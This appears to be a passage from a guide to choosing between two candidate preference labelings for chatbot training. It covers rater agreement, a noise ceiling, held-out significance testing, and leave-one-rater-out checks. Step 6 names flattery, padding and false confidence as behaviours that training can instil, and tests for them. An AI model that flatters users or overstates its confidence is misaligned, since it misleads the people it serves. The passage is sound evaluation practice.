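1. **Measure agreement on pairs where the candidates differ.** Find about 30 new pairs that F and G rank in opposite ways, and show each one to three raters, preferably including some new people. Raters who choose at random would agree with each other on roughly 40% to 60% of these pairs. If the result falls in that range, buying more labels is premature, and the developer should ask the raters for their reasons.

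2. **Repeat some comparisons.** Show each rater 15 to 20 of the same pairs again after a delay. If they mostly repeat their own choices but still disagree with each other, the developer has to decide whose preferences the chatbot should follow before going on.

3. **Compute the ceiling.** If the raters do want the same thing, convert their agreement into an error rate and the ceiling it sets. At 0.16, the ceiling corresponds to a coefficient of 0.68. F's perfect score on R2's labels is above this limit, but with only ten labels that could be luck. The error rate also determines how many pairs the next step needs.

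4. **Test on held-out comparisons.** Use new differing pairs that played no part in building or shortlisting the candidates, and set the rule for winning in advance. With 65 pairs and one label for each, a candidate would have to win at least 41 to pass at the 5% level. If neither does, the developer can collect more labels or choose on other grounds, such as cost.

5. **Redo the choice without each rater.** Spread the new labels over enough people that no one person supplies a large share. If leaving out one rater still reverses the result, look at that person's answers and recruit more raters before choosing.

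6. **Inspect the trained behaviour.** Train a chatbot briefly on the winning candidate and compare its answers with those of the current version. Include questions that invite flattery, padding or false confidence, and have some of the answers checked by people with more time and knowledge than the original raters. If they find a serious fault, the developer should hold the release and add comparisons that show it, even if the candidate won every earlier test.
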